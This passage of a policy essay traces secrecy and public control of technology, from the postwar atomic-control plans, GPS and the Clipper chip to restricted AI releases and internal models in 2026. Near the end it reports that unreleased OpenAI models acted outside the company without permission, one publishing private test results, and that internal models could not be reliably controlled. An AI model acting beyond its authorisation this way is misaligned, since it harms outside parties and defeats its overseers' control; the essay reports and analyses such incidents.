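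Roosevelt's main reaction to meeting Bohr was to suspect that he was a security risk, though Bohr left thinking he had made an impression. Churchill described Bohr as "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) told this story in *International Control of Powerful Technology* while looking for lessons about AI and other new technologies. Telling Stalin about the project would have given away less than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed, because his spies had already reported it.

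That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant made a more practical proposal. They thought other countries could catch up within four years, so they advised sharing scientific findings with everyone and keeping only manufacturing and military details secret.

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal produced the first detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer wrote most of the report.

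The consultants began with the technical problem that most of the steps that lead to a power station also lead to a bomb. If countries ran their own mines and plants and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to watch every stage and guess what the operators intended. The inspectors would need to be excellent scientists, and few of them would want to do police work. Countries would also resent having so many foreigners looking around.

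The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every plant and reactor that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could carry out safer activities under licence. An inspector who found a uranium mine in national hands would not need to work out its purpose, because having one would break the rules. Since mining is the first step towards a bomb, other countries would have time to react. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

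This system depended on controlling materials instead of information. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quoted the report's promise that once the plan was fully working "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy". Even so, the consultants could not be completely open in the report. They proposed keeping the metal thorium out of reactors but did not explain why, because, as Wu pointed out, the fact that a reactor could turn thorium into fissile material was still classified.

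Two of the report's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb, but this never worked as intended. Uranium also turned out to be more common than people thought in 1946, which made a monopoly on mining unrealistic by the 1950s.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the failure

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and changed it substantially before presenting it on June 14, 1946. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal.

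| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the mines | The international authority | Mostly private companies, under inspection | Each country |
| What comes first | Sharing information in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | At the end of the process | Once the system is in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
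| Who punishes violators | Left open | The UN, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

Baruch cared most about the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. He did not want a country that broke the rules to be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the veto mattered little, because if a great power started building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war however the Security Council voted.

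The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with America's ignorance of its atomic research and uranium supplies. Baruch wanted it to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, since America would have had to disarm before there was a system to check that others were not building bombs.

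Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act six weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act banned sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress had declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu thought the ban might have made foreign governments doubt that the United States meant to give up its monopoly, though she credited Congress with providing that a future treaty would override the Act.

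At the end of 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote achieved little because no plan could work without the Soviet Union. The talks dragged on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### How much was secrecy to blame?

Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy made American decisions about the bomb worse. Their best example is the forecast of how long the American monopoly would last. Groves usually said 20 years, partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore. He would not discuss that effort, so others could not check his reasoning. Bush and Conant estimated three or four years, which was about right, but secrecy rules kept them and other sceptics from arguing their case properly. Truman believed Groves, and expecting a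 20-year monopoly gave him much less reason to bargain the bomb away.

Military planners were also badly informed. Their January 1946 plan for attacking 17 Soviet cities called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

The public debate suffered too. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone who had it build a bomb, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and the hard part was industrial. In a September 1945 survey, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret, but 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. Officials had also been very late to think seriously about international control, because so few of them had known a bomb was being built.

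The evidence that secrecy damaged trust is weaker. News of Soviet spying in February 1946 reduced American support for cooperation, even among some scientists. But Zaidi and Dafoe said only that secrecy "may have contributed" to distrust between the American and Soviet governments, which had many other reasons to distrust each other. They also noted that secrecy can help rivals cooperate by letting leaders make offers that their own hawks would otherwise attack, as when President Nixon secretly prepared his opening to China.

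Zaidi and Dafoe called the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning it had enough causes to produce it several times over. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb because the Army was shrinking and could not have defended western Europe without it. The two countries were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. American policy was also muddled. Departments competed to control it, and too much depended on personalities like Baruch's.

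Inspection was a harder problem, because a system thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. Greater American openness could not have removed that danger. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that only a very different situation, such as a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power, might have. They had much less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones, and this is only one case. Still, the two governments' aims were so far apart that it is hard to see how sharing more information within Washington could have produced a treaty.

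Oppenheimer took a similar view in 1948. He wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he also accused American politicians of preaching openness while guarding their own secrets.

### The *Progressive* case

For decades no court ruled on whether the government could enforce the born-secret rule against a private citizen. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to change an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, refused a similar request about Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works.

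Morland had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was stopping citizens from debating nuclear weapons. On Morland's behalf, Congressman Ronald Dellums had sent questions about plutonium production to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's weapons work, and the department classified the questions. Morland spent six months piecing together the design from published sources and from interviews at weapons plants that the department had allowed him to visit.

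American courts very rarely allow prior restraint, an order that blocks something before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Department of Energy argued that Morland's article was different because it described a current weapon rather than past events, and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically let the government seek such orders. The magazine replied that everything in the article was already public.

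Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in March 1979. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Morland and his editors had refused security clearances because accepting them would have meant promising to keep secrets. Their lawyers accepted clearances and could attend the closed hearings, but could not tell their clients what they heard.

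The order lasted six months. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had worked out from public sources. The *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case as pointless, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

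The case settled little in law. No appeals court ruled on it, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Warren's decision shows that a judge may block publication when the subject is frightening enough, but it does not bind other courts. The Justice Department decided not to prosecute anyone, and Congress held hearings but left the rule in place.

The case showed that the government could silence one magazine for a while but could not stop a stranger from reaching similar conclusions. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asked whether the design had really been secret if Morland could find it. In one sense it had been, because only the lawsuit confirmed his guesses.

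India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, though some experts doubt those claims, and no public evidence shows that either country relied on Morland's article. Warren's fears may still have been reasonable, because he had to decide before anyone could know whether the article would help another country build a bomb. But as with the first atomic bombs, knowing how the weapon works turned out to be a small part of making one.

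### What opened in the 1950s

Parts of the field had opened up long before Morland wrote. *Public Law 235* (U.S. Congress, 1951) allowed the commission to share some Restricted Data with other countries, provided the Joint Committee was informed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share reactor technology with countries that promised not to build weapons.

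In 1954, Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let the commission declassify whole categories of information and to make it keep looking for more to release. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* still requires this "continuous review." The new Act also let companies own reactors, and in 1964 Congress let them own fissile material.

So reactors became less secret as they became less publicly owned. The two changes helped each other, since a company could hardly build a reactor from information it was not allowed to see. Government monopoly and secrecy had supported each other in the same way since 1946. The government kept both its monopoly on weapons and the secrecy around them. The 1954 definition of Restricted Data, reprinted in CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), still covered the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons.

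Summerscales argued that openness about reactors under Atoms for Peace helped countries such as India and Pakistan towards the bomb, the opposite of what Eisenhower intended. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was weaker than the authority that Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted. It inspects civilian plants but does not own the world's uranium.

### Did citizens gain any influence over weapons?

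Civilian ownership did limit the armed forces. In 1948 Truman refused to give them custody of the bombs, which stayed with the Atomic Energy Commission. But the limit weakened, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the weapons.

Citizens had much less influence over which weapons the government built. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, pressed hard for it, and Truman approved it on January 31, 1950. Elected politicians had overruled the experts, but voters knew almost nothing about the arguments on either side, including how doubtful the design was. Within two months one of the mathematicians working on the design had concluded that it would not work, and the bomb the United States eventually tested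 used a different idea.

The overseers were not always well informed either. The commission considered its early hydrogen bomb research too secret to share with its own Military Liaison Committee. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a top-secret meeting at which congressmen resolved to press the secretary of defense for information, and even there they went off the record. The Joint Committee had more power over its subject than most congressional committees, but its leading members were often enthusiasts for atomic weapons, and other legislators knew too little to challenge them. This was close to the rule by guardians that Robert Dahl criticized, although some of these guardians were elected.

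Citizens had more influence when they could see a weapon's effects. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test gave radiation sickness to the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about fallout grew over the next few years and was one reason the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. The size of the nuclear stockpile had no such visible effect, and although Americans had owned and paid for these weapons since 1945, their government did not publish an up-to-date total until 2010.

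## Does public use of a technology make its control more legitimate?

Owning and paying for nuclear weapons gave Americans little influence over them. Some people think the public gains more influence over a technology by using it. There are four main reasons to think that public use makes control more legitimate:

- People who use a technology learn what it can do, so they are better able to judge whoever controls it.
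- Use spreads the benefits beyond the people in charge.
- If a technology reaches the public gradually, laws and habits can adapt at each step.
- Users have something to defend, and may have the numbers and skill to resist abuse.

All four could be true without giving anyone a right to control the technology. If power in a democracy needs the people's authorisation, buying a ticket or opening an account is a poor substitute, because customers have no vote on how the owner runs the business. People who come to depend on a technology may also be unable to give it up, and their dependence can look like approval.

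### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast time signals, which a receiver uses to work out where it is. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* points out that the designers had included civilian uses from the start. President Reagan is popularly credited with opening GPS to civilians after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people. His statement of September 16 (Reagan Library, 1983) offered the system to civilian aircraft once it was ready, which he expected to be in 1988.

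The US military added errors of up to about 100 metres to the civilian GPS signal, but not to its own, so that enemies could not use GPS to aim weapons. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard built ground stations that measured the errors and broadcast corrections, which let users get around them. One part of the government was therefore paying to remove errors that another part was adding. The military switched the errors off during the 1991 Gulf War because many of its troops were carrying civilian receivers.

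In May 2000, President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said civilians would be able to locate themselves up to ten times more accurately. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) presented the change as a response to civilian and commercial users. But the Pentagon had also concluded that it no longer needed the errors, according to Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000), and it had found ways to block the civilian signal in a chosen region. In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites that could not add the errors, which the official page *Selective Availability* says removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users.

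Public use of GPS gave civilians some influence over it. From 1996, the Departments of Transportation and Defense jointly chaired the board that set GPS policy. But the armed forces still run the satellites, and they stopped adding deliberate errors to the civilian signal only once they had another way to deny the signal to an enemy.

Americans and Kenyans can use the same GPS signal, but only Americans can vote for the president, who commands the military that runs the system. Any democratic authority GPS has therefore comes from elections, not from public use. European governments did not want to depend on a foreign military, so they built their own system, Galileo, which began service in 2016.

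### The Clipper chip

Users had more power over cryptography. GCHQ had kept its public-key methods secret, but academics published their own versions in the 1970s. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. American export law treated strong cryptography as a weapon, and the government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996.

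In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting the police listen. The NSA designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent its identity and an encrypted copy of the key to that call. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key and use them to decrypt the call. Buying the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

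In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users make encrypted calls the police could not unlock. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took less than an hour on average.

The US government adopted the Clipper standard in February 1994 despite public protest. Officials had received more than 300 comments, nearly all hostile, and 80% of Americans polled by Time/CNN that year opposed the chip once they heard what it did. The chip failed because hardly anyone outside the government bought it. American companies also feared that foreign customers would refuse phones that the government could tap. In 2000 the government gave up most of its export controls on cryptography.

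This is the best historical evidence that public use can limit what a state imposes, but whether people could run the technology themselves mattered more than how many used it. In October 1994 Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. Nearly every American used a telephone, but they could not run their own telephone networks. The same law left them free to use encryption software, which they could run themselves.

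To refuse a technology, users also have to know about it. Customers could boycott the Clipper chip because the government had announced it. They could not respond the same way to the NSA's efforts to weaken commercial encryption, which were secret until Edward Snowden's documents revealed them in 2013.

A boycott also differs from a democratic decision. People who buy secure telephones are a small and unusual part of the electorate, and an elected government may have good reasons to tap a kidnapper's calls. Users of cryptography limited the government's power, but this gave them no authority to decide how much surveillance the country should have.

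### Civil nuclear power

Widespread use of nuclear power did not always lead to public consent. France began a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament. It drew large protests in its early years, and in 1977 a police grenade killed a demonstrator near the planned reactor at Creys-Malville. Most French people later came to accept nuclear power, which supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity by 1990. West Germans protested too, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, although nuclear power had supplied about 30% of its electricity in 2000.

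People learn almost nothing about reactors by using nuclear electricity, because it comes out of the same socket as electricity from coal. The benefits also go to everyone on the grid, while people who live near a plant bear more of the risk. A company finished the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, near New York City, for about $6 billion but never put it into commercial service. County officials decided that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in emergency planning.

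Finnish law lets a municipality veto a nuclear waste repository on its land. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, where reactors had operated since the late 1970s, voted 20 to 7 to accept one. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which has no nuclear power station, and overrode the governor's objection in 2002. Opposition continued, and the repository has never opened.

Finland and Nevada differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether familiarity or the veto made agreement easier. But approval means little when people cannot refuse, so the veto gave the Finnish vote its authority.

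### The case for gradual deployment of AI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long argued that the public should get AI in steps. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology, experience its good and bad effects, and write rules. He thought people could then work out together what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low.

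OpenAI had tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues text. In February it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy.

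OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and the delay gave researchers some time to study how to detect machine-written text. We can't tell from one release whether GPT-2 did little harm because of the delay or because it wasn't capable enough to do much. OpenAI also chose the stages itself, so the staged release gave the public no control, even if it helped people adapt.

Releasing a technology in steps helps society adapt only if institutions can respond before the next step, and in 2026 they struggled to do so. On June 2, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to design a voluntary process for testing new models. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that this process did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 later that month, so OpenAI and the government improvised one.

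### Do people who use AI trust its developers?

If AI companies earned their authority through public use, we might expect heavy users to trust them more and want less government involvement. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The polling firm YouGov conducted it online in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government scored 20% and independent experts 43%.

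The survey reported separately on 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, though Anthropic did not publish the figures. They were also much less likely to want AI slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents.

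The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that using AI made them more trusting. Daily users were more often young, male and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Trust may also lead people to use AI. A University of South Carolina survey found that lack of trust was the main reason Americans avoided ChatGPT, though it asked about the tools and not the companies behind them. An experiment that gave some people access at random would provide better evidence.

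Even if use increases trust, the survey is evidence against treating use as permission. The heaviest users liked AI more than other people did but still wanted somebody other than its makers to have a say.

### Who got the restricted models of 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began offering some of their most capable models only to approved users. The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The last two come from Roytburg and Nolan and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

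| Model | First users | Who chose them | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic | To let defenders find and fix software flaws first |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | OpenAI | The model refuses fewer risky requests |
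| GPT-Rosalind (April) | American organisations doing biological research | OpenAI | To prevent biological misuse |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | About 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name | OpenAI, with the US government's approval | The government's security concerns |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June, after a suspension) | Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies | The US government and Anthropic | The government's security concerns |

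Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people rely on. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is a sensible means of rationing a scarce defence, but it favours large institutions. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need such tools eventually.

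OpenAI said it preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, to picking users by hand. It wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It opened its wider cyber programme, which offers less powerful tools, to thousands of individuals. But OpenAI's own staff reviewed applications for GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's *Request access*, and organisations outside the United States had to wait until September. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, citing *TIME*, reported that Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, worried about fairness to foreign scientists because it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside American institutions.

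The government then took over part of the decision about who could use the models. In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, and the company could comply only by shutting off both for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the problem minor.

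Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 that day, and none of them had any say in it. The government lifted the order 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). They concluded that Europe needed its own supply of AI, as Europe had already concluded about GPS.

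GPT-5.6 was the first model that the US government asked an American AI company to restrict before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the government was in effect licensing AI models without published criteria or a right of appeal. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The government also lifted this restriction, in July, after its testers had examined the model.

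An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what risks the public should run. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a clear and transparent process. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this position, but the position is sound because citizens cannot have authorised rules that nobody has written down.

### The open-weights letter

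A company that offers a model as a service can withdraw it, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. On July 24, 2026, a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter in support of models with downloadable weights. The signatories argued in the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), that such models spread the economic benefits of AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also expected outside researchers to find and repair flaws that a closed company might miss. They asked politicians to pay for shared data and computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

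More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed, although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Many signatories stood to gain from wider use of AI because they sell chips, computing services or products that run on other companies' models.

Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objected that publishing weights lets people use a company's product without giving them any part in owning or directing it. The company still decides what to build next, often keeps its training data and methods private, and need not consult the workers or communities it affects. A few companies, several of which had signed the letter, also control the chips and data centres needed to run a large model widely.

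The objection is right about ownership and direction, but it gives too little weight to the power to refuse. A hospital running an open model on its own computers on June 12 could have kept using it, while every Fable 5 customer lost access. Like people who already had PGP, people who have downloaded a model's weights can ignore the supplier's later decisions. But they can't make the supplier build a safer or more useful model next time, and unless they can afford to train their own, they will depend on someone else for newer ones.

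### Misuse

Public use gives a technology to criminals as well as everyone else. If one user in ten million wanted to kill a large number of people, a service with 300 million users would have 30 such users. They could do little harm with a word processor, but they could do enormous harm with a product that helped them make a disease more deadly. The more harm one person can do with a technology, the weaker the argument for letting everyone use it. Few people would argue, for example, that selling atomic bombs to the public would make control of nuclear weapons more democratic.

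Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. An AI model that can find a flaw for a company to repair can also find it for an attacker. Mythos Preview's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said checking and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. If everyone had received the model at once, attackers could have used many of those flaws before anyone fixed them.

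A restricted release gives defenders time, though probably not much. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Vesti.bg cited an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that open models had historically trailed closed ones by 3 to 7 months. It also mentioned reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos. This evidence supports a temporary restriction much better than a permanent one.

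Companies can also give the public a model while holding back its most dangerous abilities. In tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had said it would limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Anthropic's two best models in November were likewise a single system, offered to the public with safeguards as Fable 5.2 and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

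This approach keeps most of the benefits of public use, but it has drawbacks. Safeguards sometimes block honest researchers, and Anthropic had to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. The company also doubted that any developer could make safeguards that nobody can get around. With a hosted model, the developer can at least watch for attacks, repair the safeguards and cut off the attacker. People can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, and the open-weights letter acknowledged that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The letter argued that defenders need equally good models. That is a reasonable answer for software, which people can patch quickly, but a poor one for biology, because the human body can't be patched that way.

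Misuse of AI would harm many people who have never used it. Someone who dies in an engineered epidemic did not consent to the risk just because others found a chatbot useful, and neither a developer's customers nor its approved partners can consent for her.

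## How much of frontier AI is secret in 2026, and can it stay secret?

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly announced the AI models that they offered only to approved users in 2026. Both companies also have internal models that only their own staff use. Outsiders know these models exist, but usually learn what a particular one can do only if the company tells them or something goes wrong.

AI companies and the US government keep several different things secret, and outsiders know more about some than others:

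| What is secret | What outsiders knew in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existence of internal models | That the leading companies have them, but not how many |
| Capabilities of those models | A few announced results and some anonymous accounts from staff |
| Training methods | The general approach, but few of the details a rival would want |
| Weights | Everything for open-weight models, nothing for closed ones |
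| Internal uses | Occasional figures that companies chose to publish |
| Government testing rules | A presidential order, and press reports of what officials told companies |

The existence of internal models is a shallow secret, but a particular ability can be a deep one.

Companies publish a little about how they use AI internally. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show that AI does much of the companies' work, but not what the work is for or who checks it.

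### The gap between internal and released models

Companies have announced results from models that outsiders cannot use. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with help from an unreleased Claude model. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

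These proofs show that the internal models are very capable, but not how far ahead of public models they are. Measuring that gap would require giving public models the same problems, computing power and expert guidance. A company can spend far more on one problem than most customers could afford, so some of the difference may come from how it uses a model.

Late in 2026 the news site Axios published a report based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today's summary, both companies' unreleased models were far more capable than their public ones, and researchers had found no reliable way to control them during internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for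 internal use only.

Anonymous sources are hard to check, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to journalists. But two dozen people at two rival companies are better evidence than one leaker, and the companies' replies were consistent with much of what they said. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Like most insiders who go to the press, these employees described what the technology could do and how their employers were handling it, but revealed little about how to build it.

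On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made part of the debate public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

Delaying training could narrow the gap between internal and public models, while pausing releases could widen it. If the pause lasts longer than the delay, Anthropic's staff will be using models further ahead of those its customers have. The company may have good safety reasons for this, but it leaves outsiders less able to judge the technology for themselves.

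A model kept inside a company can still affect people outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which unreleased models acted outside the company without permission. One affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, a model published test results that OpenAI wanted to keep private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

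Such incidents can reveal an internal model to outsiders, though not always quickly. Transformer calculated that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to publish the test results. During that time, the company celebrated the model's mathematical ability without mentioning its misbehaviour.

### What companies must disclose

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI by October, when senators left Washington to campaign, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Three states have laws that mention internal models:

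| Law | In force | What it requires about internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published approach to managing the risks, and regular confidential reports to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published approach, in nearly the same words as California's |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Some coverage of internal use, with outside audits of companies' safety plans from 2028 |

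The California and New York laws require a developer to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", but neither sets a minimum standard for what the developer must do about that risk. Illinois' auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but need not judge whether the plan is adequate.

California also requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where one adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. If the adviser finds something alarming, he can alert the attorney general, but Transformer reported that even the governor could not order the company to change what it was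 doing.

A company can apparently obey all three laws without telling the public that it has a new internal model or what the model can do. The laws may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident either. Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thought it fell below the reporting threshold in all three.

Companies have also made voluntary promises. After meeting President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, hire independent auditors, and have a committee of each company's board review its progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

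On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. With an auditor, at least someone outside a company's management would know about its internal models. What citizens learned would depend on what the auditor was free to publish.

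### The testing rules that the White House kept private

The federal government also keeps secrets about AI, including most of its rules for testing new models. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), or Executive Order 14409, set up a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

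The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but industry figures objected. The final order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

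Officials finished the framework at the start of August and presented it to companies at the White House, but decided not to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition, and it excludes open-weight models. During the review, companies must keep a model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

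Even the companies lack a full record of the rules. They had seen a draft, but officials let no one at the August meeting scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

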